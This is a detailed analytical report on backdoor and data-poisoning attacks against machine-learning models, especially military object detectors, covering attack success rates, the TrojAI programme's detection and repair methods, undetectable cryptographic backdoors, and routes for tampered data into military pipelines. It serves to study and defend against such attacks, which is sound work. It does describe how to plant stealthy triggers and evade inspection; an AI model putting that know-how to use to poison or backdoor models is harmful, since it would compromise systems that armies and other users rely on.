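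A detector has to find and label several objects in a large scene, and a patch must interfere with that process in the right place. TNO chose a particularly demanding version, in which one patch in the corner had to change the label of every vehicle, wherever it stood. Chan and colleagues found other goals easier. They patched 10 percent of the images to teach detectors to report a person wherever the patch appeared, which worked more than 95 percent of the time. In military use, a painted square that a detector reports as a tank would be a very cheap decoy.

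Making an object vanish was harder. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the patch hid between 55 and 80 percent of the people in the test images. In one variation, Chan and colleagues patched only 1 percent of the images. The patch then hid 37 percent of the sheep it was meant to hide, compared with 5 percent when they tested the same patch on a clean detector. The attack was unreliable, but this comparison shows that the patch itself was responsible, which TNO could not establish.

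*CIS-BA* (2025) describes a more efficient attack, whose trigger is an arrangement of objects instead of a patch. The researchers trained YOLOv3 to react to a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success levelled off once such images made up 0.9 percent of the training set, and detection on clean input remained stable. TNO also tested YOLOv3, but the lowest rate it tried was more than 20 times higher. The *CIS-BA* figures come from a single test video, so they show that low rates can work on a detector but not that they usually do.

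The best evidence that these attacks often fail comes from *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), which retested several earlier attacks and found that published success rates had hidden many failures. When a patch on an object was supposed to change its label, the detectors reported the false label almost every time, but in 45 to 76 percent of cases on MS COCO they also reported the true one. An analyst would then see two boxes around the same tank, one marked "truck" and one marked "tank", which would give the attack away if it happened often.

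Attacks meant to hide objects did worse. On two of the three detectors in the MS COCO tests, the existing attacks hid between 29 and 62 percent of the objects. Poisoning a larger share of the images helped little unless it also seriously harmed clean performance. The third detector, a transformer called DINO, was easier to poison. One attack hid 98 percent of the objects, and clean mAP fell from 0.504 to 0.416. TNO's Grounding DINO is derived from that design, so the newer detectors that learn best from scarce military images may also be easier to poison, but the experiments on YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 can't show whether they are.

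Dunnett and colleagues got reliable results only by assuming a stronger attacker who controls the training. They added a penalty that grows whenever the model recognises an object carrying the trigger. The trigger then hid over 95 percent of the objects from all three detectors, usually with little loss of performance on clean images. An attacker who controls the training doesn't need to slip images into a dataset, and cleaning the dataset would not stop the attack.

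Moving from digital to real triggers also weakens the attack. In the same study, detectors trained with the penalty missed 93 to 98 percent of traffic signs when the team inserted a blue square digitally at a fixed position. In photographs of real signs with a real blue square, they missed 60 to 85 percent. A patch on a moving tank, under dust and seen from a kilometre away, would probably be even less effective.

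### Poison with correct labels

The labels on TNO's patched images can give them away as well as the patch, because anyone who looks at a tank labelled "truck" can see that something is wrong. A clean-label backdoor avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to choose. The altered images are still evidence for the correct label, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger, and early versions of the attack had to alter a larger share of the images as a result. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes one that altered 30 percent of the images of one handwritten digit, and contrasts it with attacks that changed labels and needed only 1 to 4 percent of the samples.

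Newer methods have largely closed that gap for classifiers. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested four clean-label backdoors that altered 1 percent of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. The backdoors succeeded 90 to 94 percent of the time, and the networks still classified about 95 percent of clean images correctly.

People are poor at spotting such images. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86 percent of the poisoned images that had correct labels. If 1 percent of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poisoned image must check about 300 images for a 95 percent chance of finding one, while an inspector who recognises only 14 percent of them must check about 2,100.

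Automatic cleaning has to balance removing the poison against keeping the data. SAGE compares every training image with a few expert-verified examples, by default 20 clean and two poisoned. It cut the success rates of the four backdoors to between 13 and 46 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. A rival method, FLARE, cut the success rates to between 5 and 10 percent, but it discarded so many images that accuracy fell to around 50 percent. Losing such a large share of images would be even more damaging for an army with only a few dozen photographs of a launcher.

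SAGE also requires somebody to have already found two poisoned images. Most other methods in this family, like AutoDetect, rely on a set of images that the developer believes to be clean. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such method perform worse than chance. TNO's standard for the military dataset is based on 99 images, and the team did not test what happens if one of them is poisoned.

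Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks would be much more dangerous than their own attack if somebody adapted them to detectors. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) had already described an adaptation, which places triggers in the background of training images so that a detector learns to treat anything carrying a trigger as background. When Dunnett and colleagues retested it, it hid only 32 to 38 percent of objects. Varying the trigger size raised this to between 55 and 80 percent, but on DINO, where the attack was most successful, mAP on clean images fell from 0.504 to 0.385. So far, it is doubtful that clean-label poisoning threatens detectors, although it is a proven threat to classifiers.

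### Counting examples instead of percentages

Most of these studies give the amount of poison as a percentage of the dataset. For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports an experiment on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Their training text included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

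The team saw the same pattern when it poisoned the data used later in training to teach an already trained model to refuse harmful requests. TNO's experiment is closer to this case, since TNO also started with trained models and added a small specialised dataset.

If the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of falsified images rather than their percentage, TNO's high percentages would mainly reflect the small size of its dataset. The dataset has only 1,456 images, so even at 40 percent the team can have falsified no more than 582. In a collection of 100,000 images, the same number would be 0.6 percent, too little to lower the F1 score much and easy to miss in a spot check.

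There is evidence against applying the rule to detectors, however. Chan and colleagues altered tens of thousands of images when they poisoned 30 percent of MS COCO, yet their attack on every object in the picture succeeded less often than it did on VOC2007, which has fewer than 10,000 images in total. They attribute a similar gap in a related attack to the many small objects in MS COCO. A detector may also need more examples to learn a patch on a vehicle, because the patch's appearance changes with distance, angle and light, while a trigger phrase is always the same string of characters. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't carry over to target detectors, though it is probably still good advice not to judge a dataset safe merely because an attacker could poison only a tiny share of it.

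Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor in both language models and object detectors, but not reliably. In the language models, the backdoor's effect faded slowly. When Chan and colleagues trained poisoned detectors further on a clean dataset, the success rate of the attack that TNO later adapted fell from 48 percent to about 14 percent. The attack that makes a detector report a person who isn't there still worked more than 92 percent of the time.

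### When clean data strengthens the poison

An experimenter can separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their percentage by keeping the poisoned images fixed and adding clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues used this method in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) and found that adding clean images can make the poison stronger. They took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Afterwards, the patch almost always made the network read a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, but it did so for only 9.8 percent of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

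The team then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, and the figure rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so more data alone did not cause the increase.

In the first training set, every low digit had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to associate the label with the digit's shape, the patch, or the combination. Adding clean, correctly labelled low digits rules out the shape and leaves the patch as the cue. The Missouri team that searched for Chinese missile sites used the same kind of contrast for a good purpose when it added empty launch pads to its "no launcher" images.

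Clarke and colleagues summarise the effect in a simple statistical model. The share of the unwanted behaviour that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how readily the model attributes the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The curve resembles what the team measured in one language model, where a hidden tendency to answer in German rose from 0 to 72 percent of replies as the clean examples increased from none to 100,000.

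If an army checks a contractor's images by training a trial model on that batch alone, the patch might appear to affect only the vehicle types in the batch. It could then affect launchers and radars too once the army mixes the batch with its own clean pictures of the same vehicles. A program like AutoDetect avoids this problem because it searches for the patch itself.

The only image model in the study was the digit reader, so it is unknown whether detectors behave this way. The effect also doesn't explain TNO's weak results, because at least 60 percent of the images in every training set were clean pictures of the same three classes. The detectors therefore had plenty of clean images to compare with the patched ones and could learn the patch from the difference.

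### Poisoned radar and satellite models

Researchers have studied poisoning much less in models trained on overhead imagery than in models trained on ordinary photographs. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an early attack that added patterns to satellite images of land use and changed their labels. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) notes that such threats had "rarely been studied" in remote sensing and proposes a less visible method. The method splits the training image and a trigger image into coarse and fine detail, blends these components, and reassembles them into one image. Because this spreads the trigger over the whole picture, a program that looks for a small odd patch would probably miss it.

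A Chinese patent, *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, covers software that searches for the best trigger to insert into a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The software then rates the resulting model on accuracy, concealment and attack success, which TNO also had to trade off against each other. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) deals with models that several sites train together by exchanging weights while each keeps its own images. An attacker who compromises one site could add triggers to its images, which the other sites could not inspect. The researchers propose a defence that includes training on images with realistic radar noise.

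These works make it likely that somebody could poison a radar classifier with digital triggers. A trigger on a real vehicle would also have to reflect radar and stay recognisable as the vehicle turns. An enemy might use three metal plates that form an inside corner, which reflect strongly over a fairly wide range of angles. But the French group's training method deletes a random half of each vehicle's brightest points, which might stop a network from learning such a trigger. Both ideas are conjecture until somebody tests them with a real radar.

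## IARPA's search for backdoors in trained models

TNO's AutoDetect looks for patches in a dataset, so it cannot help an army that buys a finished model and never sees the training images. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in trained models. Its research teams became good at recognising the kinds of backdoor that the testers had planted, especially in small models, but were less successful at removing them. Cryptographers have also proved that an attacker who controls the training can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

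### What an ordinary test leaves out

Suppose a contractor delivers a launcher detector with a backdoor that makes it report no launcher when the vehicle has a white ring on its roof. The army tests the detector on 4,000 pictures, half of which show launchers, none with a ring. The table compares the detector with a clean model that is otherwise the same, and also covers 100 pictures that the army does not have.

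| Test images | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 taken in summer | 1,960 right | 1,960 right |
| 2,000 taken in snow | 1,400 right | 1,400 right |
| 100 launchers with a white ring (not in the army's test) | 97 right | 3 right |

The army's test shows that accuracy falls from 98 percent in summer to 70 percent in snow, which is a serious fault. It can't reveal the backdoor, because the two models differ only in the last row and the army has no reason to photograph launchers with white rings. Even if one launcher picture in 100,000 showed such a ring, the 2,000 launcher pictures in the test would have only a 2 percent chance of including one, and the resulting mistake would be one of about 640.

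Guessing the trigger doesn't work well either. With 50 shapes, 10 colours and 20 positions, there are 10,000 combinations, and trying each on 100 pictures would take a million tests. Those tests would still miss a trigger whose shape was not among the 50.

### Building 19,264 test models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains why TrojAI inspected models instead of datasets. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt models trained by others, and can see little or none of the original data. Inspecting the model also covers attacks that alter its weights directly, without changing the data.

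NIST, which ran most of the tests, and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In the early image rounds, the testers pasted a traffic sign onto each street photograph, put a coloured polygon on some of the signs and changed the labels of those signs. They often put polygons on other kinds of sign too but left those labels correct, so the model had to learn that the polygon changes the answer only on, say, a stop sign. Clarke and colleagues' digit reader learned to respond to its patch from the same kind of contrast.

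Some triggers worked only in one position or colour, and others were a colour filter over the whole picture. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could also remove a box, move it or add a false one.

A badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs can appear to have a backdoor. The testers therefore required high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial patterns as far as was reasonable. They set aside more than 28,000 other models that were either too inaccurate or not needed.

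The research teams received some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, to develop their detectors. The rest stayed on NIST's servers. A team could submit its software about twice a day, and NIST ran it without an internet connection and returned a score. NIST also kept back a further group of models, the holdout set, to check whether teams were gradually fitting their software to the test. After an early change, the main score was AUROC, which TNO also used for AutoDetect. Here it measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

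### Statistics of the weights

A backdoor can leave unusual numbers in a model's weights, which a defender can look for without running the model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes the simplest case, a trigger that turns every image into the same class. The last layer of a network computes a weighted total of the image's features for each class, and in most common designs the features are never negative. If a trigger is to turn anything into a lorry, the total for "lorry" has to be the highest whatever else the image contains. Training tends to achieve this by raising the weights for "lorry", so their average ends up higher than that of the other classes. One TrojAI team looked for such an average with Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier:

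Q = (highest average − next highest) / (highest average − lowest)

If the "lorry" weights average 0.09 and the averages for the other nine classes range from −0.02 to 0.02, Q is 0.64, a value that ten ordinary classes would rarely produce. A trigger that affects only one class doesn't need such a broad increase in weights, so this test may miss it.

Other TrojAI teams used many more statistics. They took models they knew to be clean or backdoored and calculated each layer's smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of its weights, and its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones using these statistics, then used it to classify unknown models. One team's version took about ten minutes to check all the models in a reinforcement learning round.

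This method can fail because equivalent networks can have their weights in different orders. If somebody swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the weights are in different places. Networks that start training from different random weights differ in this way too. A classifier that compares the five-thousandth weight of one model with the five-thousandth weight of another may therefore be comparing unrelated weights.

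One team tried sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them. It tested this on models from a separate competition, all trained from random starting weights. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that read traffic signs. But on TrojAI's image models from September 2022, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of network. Those models had mostly started from the same public networks, so their weights were already in matching order and sorting only discarded information. Weight analysis therefore probably succeeded in that round partly because the models had a common origin, and an army examining a contractor's network may not have such models.

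Weight analysis also did worse as models grew. A backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny weight changes, each of which looks like ordinary variation. Spreading it is even easier when the network is oversized for a simple task, because the task makes little use of many of the weights.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. The defender takes a few clean images, picks a class that an attacker might have chosen, and pastes a patch on each image x:

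patched image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here p holds the patch's colours, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's score for the chosen class, and adjusts p and m to bring down

penalty for any other answer + λ × size of m

The search repeats this many times. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the patch small. Without it, the search could cover a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. The defender then repeats the search for the other classes. If an unusually small patch is enough to make the model assign nearly every image to one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

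The method is slow because a model with 50 classes has 2,450 pairs of true and false answers to try. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, gives each candidate class a short trial and then spends most of its time on those whose patches are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier programs.

Object detectors are harder to scan, since they may produce thousands of candidate boxes for one image and the trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finishes in a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those that respond.

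Trigger inversion produces a patch that a person can look at and test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But inversion assumes the trigger is small and consistent. A filter over the whole picture breaks that assumption, and a trigger that works only in one position might too.

### Detection scores

The best trigger inversion programs scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021. The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in five later rounds.

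| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 (attribution) |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 (attribution) |

The two object detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on having similar models to learn from. In August 2022 the object detectors were of two types and used one dataset. The February 2023 round had three types and several datasets, and weight analysis scored 21 points lower, while trigger inversion scored only three points lower. Each score is the best of several attempts, so a program chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

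As with AutoDetect, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. A detector with a score of 0.93 might flag 85 percent of backdoored models and 15 percent of clean ones. If an army buys 100 models and one has a backdoor, the detector would flag about 16 models, at least 15 of them clean. Half the models in TrojAI's tests had backdoors, but the share in practice is probably far lower. Reese and colleagues report that running the programme's methods on models from public repositories uncovered no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

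In the reinforcement learning rounds, an agent had to cross a small grid to a green square without stepping into lava. To plant a backdoor, the testers reversed the reward whenever the trigger appeared, so the agent learned to walk into the lava. In July 2023 the trigger was an artificial change to the agent's input. In August it was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, which could occur naturally in the maze. The second kind is closer to what an enemy could do in the field, where arranging objects in front of a sensor is easier than altering its signal.

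A team from the research institute SRI achieved the perfect scores marked "attribution" without reconstructing the trigger. It calculated how much each part of the agent's view pushed the agent towards or away from an action. Lava ahead counted against moving forward in a clean agent but not in a backdoored one, even with no trigger in view. The detector built for the July maze still scored 0.98 on the August one without adjustment.

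These results are weak evidence about air combat agents. The 714 agents from the July round take up less than a quarter of a gigabyte in total, and all the backdoors had the same effect. The programme also built a somewhat closer parallel, a simulated wheeled robot that heads for an obstacle when other vehicles flank or tail it. An enemy pilot might produce a similar trigger by flying in a certain formation.

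### Overfitting, transfer and unreliable backdoors

Many backdoor detectors are themselves trained models, so they can fail on unfamiliar data, as a launcher detector can. NIST tested this by running the detectors from each of three image rounds, all of which used traffic signs, on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's did well on the February models but poorly on those from both earlier rounds. The Purdue team's detectors transferred better with each round, though even the last ones did only reasonably well on the December models.

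Several programs also did much better on the models that teams had used for development than on the hidden test models. The Purdue team submitted three such programs in a row before correcting the problem. Programs did not score noticeably better on the hidden test models than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not exploited their repeated attempts.

In the December 2020 round, a classifier that combined the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams made better predictions than one limited to any single team's detectors, probably because different methods made different mistakes.

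The testers usually couldn't try a scanner on another kind of model, because one written for image classifiers can't read the output of an object detector or a language model. The teams could often reuse the general idea, but adapting it took a lot of work each time. An army should therefore not expect a scanner built for models trained on photographs to work on a radar model, a type that TrojAI's rounds did not include.

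NIST had mostly used backdoors that worked nearly every time, but an attacker may accept a lower success rate. If a painted ring has a 30 percent chance of hiding each launcher, an enemy with 50 launchers can expect to hide 15. Such a backdoor might need less poisoned data and leave a fainter trace in the weights.

The programme tested unreliable backdoors only in language models. In models that answer questions about a text, most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the originals had to exceed 0.75. Detectors did almost as well on these, with a median AUROC loss below 0.05. With larger language models, four detectors that had been perfect on reliable backdoors did worse on weaker ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing. This test covered only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Neither result shows how well detectors would find unreliable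 backdoors in image models, where TNO's own backdoor worked at best about half the time.

### Natural trojans

Some of the false alarms came from shortcuts that models had learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, because an enemy could exploit them much as he would a planted trigger. In their example, a model sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as strong evidence of a school. An enemy who discovers this could build one on his base. The launcher detector that relies on a concrete pad has the same weakness, and an enemy could exploit it without access to the training data.

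The testers propose measuring such a shortcut by comparing the model's error rates on images of the same true class with and without the feature, much as one would isolate the effect of TNO's patch. Suppose an army has 200 pictures of military bases, 20 of them with a soccer field. The model mistakes 8 of those 20 for schools or other sites, and 9 of the other 180. The error rates are 40 and 5 percent, so the effect is 35 percentage points, more than five times the typical variation from chance. But this check works only for features that somebody has thought to record, and only if there are enough pictures with and without them.

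Natural trojans might explain why so many detectors misclassified certain clean models. In most rounds up to December 2022, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best programs. In some rounds these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the rest. The French group's radar models also rely on adversarial training, so a scanner might raise false alarms on them too.

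Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory searched the September 2022 image models for patches that changed the answer, to find out how closely natural weaknesses resemble planted ones. Large patches nearly always worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign itself, about the size of the planted triggers, worked less often. The planted triggers worked almost every time, but no small patch succeeded more than 80 percent of the time unless the sign's correct answer, or the wrong answer the patch produced, was the same as for a planted trigger. The pattern also mattered, since random noise or an unfamiliar sign of the same size had little effect.

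On this evidence, a trigger that works nearly every time is more likely to be deliberate. The success rate is less helpful for identifying backdoors that work only sometimes, because natural weaknesses can have similar rates.

Another way to separate planted triggers from natural ones is to look at how they work inside the model. Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes in ordinary images, then classifies a suspicious patch as a natural trigger if it acts through the same features. Adding this check improved one earlier scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent. The distinction is useful for finding a saboteur, but an army about to deploy the model would want to correct either weakness.

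### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspicious model would be expensive, so in its last year TrojAI added contests in repairing them. NIST scored a repair by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S is the attack success rate and A is the accuracy on ordinary images, before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or 0.76.

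Pruning is a simple repair that deletes part of the network in the hope of removing the backdoor. In the image contest, its fidelity was 0.52, and attacks still succeeded 24 percent of the time after pruning. It also reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 percent, so an army that pruned every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones.

SRI's method did much better. It leaves the original network in place and adds a second one, which compares the original's internal activity with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects any activity that looks wrong. Attacks then succeeded 7 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 96 percent or higher. Reese and colleagues give the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. However, the team trained the second network on 288 similar sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and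 used examples of their triggers. An army would seldom have such a collection for its launcher detector.

A method called selective amnesia is designed to remove a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. It retrains the model on clean images with random labels until the model forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct labels. In reported experiments it outperformed earlier methods on images and text, but it still needs clean images with reliable labels.

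Completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a model is clean afterwards. Fidelity is a laboratory measure, because calculating it requires the trigger. An army that doesn't know the trigger can measure how much a repair has reduced the model's accuracy, but not how much of the backdoor is left.

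### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

TrojAI's scores apply to the kinds of backdoor its testers planted. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a more sophisticated attacker can plant backdoors that cannot feasibly be detected. They assume that the attacker trains the model for someone else, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. They also make standard cryptographic assumptions, essentially that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice.

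One construction uses a digital signature, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message. The attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary model, so that it gives the attacker's answer when the input contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves as before. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, so a tester could try inputs for longer than the age of the universe without triggering the backdoor. This part of the proof covers testers who can run the model but can't look inside it.

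The other construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It works for certain algorithms that start from randomly chosen features and learn how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but picks "random" numbers that contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve. Inspecting the dataset wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker hasn't changed the data.

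If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor. It doesn't contradict TrojAI's high scores, since the testers had mostly planted their backdoors by ordinary data poisoning. It is less clear how far the proof applies to targeting models. The construction that withstands full inspection covers particular training algorithms, not the usual way of training an object detector. A signature is also an exact string of data, and it would probably be hard to paint one on a roof so that it survived dust, distance and a change of angle. An attacker who could feed data directly into the army's computers would not have that difficulty.

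Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only slip false labels into a dataset has much less power. The model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the attacker's model responds to 95 percent of triggers and reacts wrongly to 2 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy would be wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

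Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this result. The attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but neither the attack nor the defender did better than chance when the trigger depended on a far more complicated secret key.

The result concerns reconstructing the rule for a trigger, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also requires examples of the trigger, and an army may have none until an attack has succeeded several times. The proof does not cover clean-label attacks that adjust the pixels of the training images, because information about the trigger then reaches the model through the images as well as the labels.

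Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe ways of getting correct answers from a model without finding out whether it has a backdoor. Their starting point is an idea called random self-reducibility, in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. A simple illustration is a model that should multiply any number x by 3. Instead of asking it about x, the user picks a random number r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

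3x = 3(x + r) − 3r

If x is the attacker's trigger, the model never receives it. If r is chosen suitably, each question on its own looks completely random. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of random questions therefore gives a wrong result at most 2 percent of the time, whatever x is. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer lowers the risk further.

The defence doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it depends on the correct answers having a known structure, as they do in multiplication. Pictures of missile launchers have no obvious equivalent, since adding a random image to a photograph of a launcher doesn't produce another picture with a predictable label.

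## How tampered data could enter a military data pipeline

To use a backdoor like those in the TrojAI tests, an enemy must first get it into an army's model. He could publish doctored files that developers download, recruit an image labeller, stage scenes for the army's drones to film, or alter the inputs to a simulator. Internet users and researchers have tampered with civilian AI systems by some of these routes. There appears to be no public case of anyone poisoning a military targeting model, even in Ukraine, which shares millions of labelled battlefield images with companies and allies.

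### Public datasets and pretrained models

Anyone can post a tampered picture on a public website or a tampered model in a public repository, but an attacker can't choose who downloads it. Military developers do use such public material. TNO built its small vehicle dataset from public internet sources, and Ukraine took publicly available AI models and trained them further on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). Chan and colleagues found that further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from an object detector.

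*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four cases of data poisoning, all from outside the military. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through conversation. The Pravda Network, an influence operation linked to Russia, has placed manipulated content in open sources such as Wikipedia, from which developers may later collect training text. In 2023, researchers demonstrated that small changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, could reach large training sets. A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could cause errors in a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner.

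Only Tay and the Pravda Network involved real manipulators, and both cases concerned chatbots, not vehicle recognition. Hershkovitz's conclusion that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" therefore fits chatbots much better than target detectors. TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attacks when they scanned models from public repositories, although a scanner can miss unfamiliar kinds of backdoor.

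The simplest check on a downloaded file is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer's hash matches the publisher's, nobody has swapped the file since publication. A hash doesn't help if the publisher poisoned the file, so the developer would then have to inspect the images or scan the model, and neither method is certain to work. An article in War on the Rocks on Chinese AI models recommends making poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers, rather than trying to make the supply chain impervious.

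### Labelling contractors and insiders

To falsify labels directly, an attacker needs an account in the labelling software or influence over somebody who has one. Large collections require many such accounts. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine went into a military training dataset in June 2026, available to NATO and Ukrainian users. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) identifies the contractor using it as Enabled Intelligence. Someone who watched 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all. A contractor has to divide such work among many people or leave much of it to software, and no single reviewer will see more than a small part.

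Bored volunteers scrawled expletives on Project Maven's imagery, a mild example of insiders spoiling military data. They were not working for an enemy, and no case of a labeller doing so appears to be public.

The usual check is to have a second person relabel a random sample. If reviewers relabel a share s of the images, and an attacker has falsified k labels, the chance that none of the false labels is in the sample is about

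(1 − s)^k

Checking a random 1 percent of the labels in a collection of 5 million images means relabelling 50,000 images. If an attacker had falsified 1,000 labels, the sample would almost certainly include some of them, but with only 100 falsified there would be a 37 percent chance that it included none.

Even when a false label is in the sample, reviewers may take it for an honest mistake. If labellers normally get 2 percent of images wrong, reviewers will find about 1,000 ordinary errors and, on average, only one of the 100 false labels. To notice sabotage, they would have to look for patterns, such as one labeller whose mistakes nearly always turn launchers into lorries. Relabelling can't expose clean-label poisoning either.

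An engineer who runs the training is more dangerous than a labeller. Dunnett and colleagues found that their backdoors in detectors became reliable only when the attacker controlled the training. The engineer could also remove images from the test set that might reveal the backdoor. Armies can reduce this risk by having separate staff keep the test set and repeat the training from a stored copy of the data. If the retrained model behaves differently, they should find out why.

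### Scenes arranged by the enemy

An enemy can influence battlefield footage without hacking a computer by changing how its own vehicles look and where they are positioned. However, it doesn't control which recordings the other side keeps, how analysts label them or when developers retrain the model.

A dummy launcher can affect training if analysts mistake it for a real one. The harm depends on how closely it resembles a real launcher. From a nearly perfect copy, the network learns little that is false about a launcher's appearance, though it will keep raising alarms at copies. From a crude dummy, it may learn that a few pipes on a trailer are enough to identify a launcher, and then mark farm equipment as well. Dummies can also cause harm when analysts label them correctly. If an enemy puts the same visible feature on all his dummies, a network might learn to dismiss anything with that feature,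 including real launchers. NIST gives a similar example, in which an attacker imitates a faulty sensor while a plant's operators collect new training data. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of attack with military vehicles.

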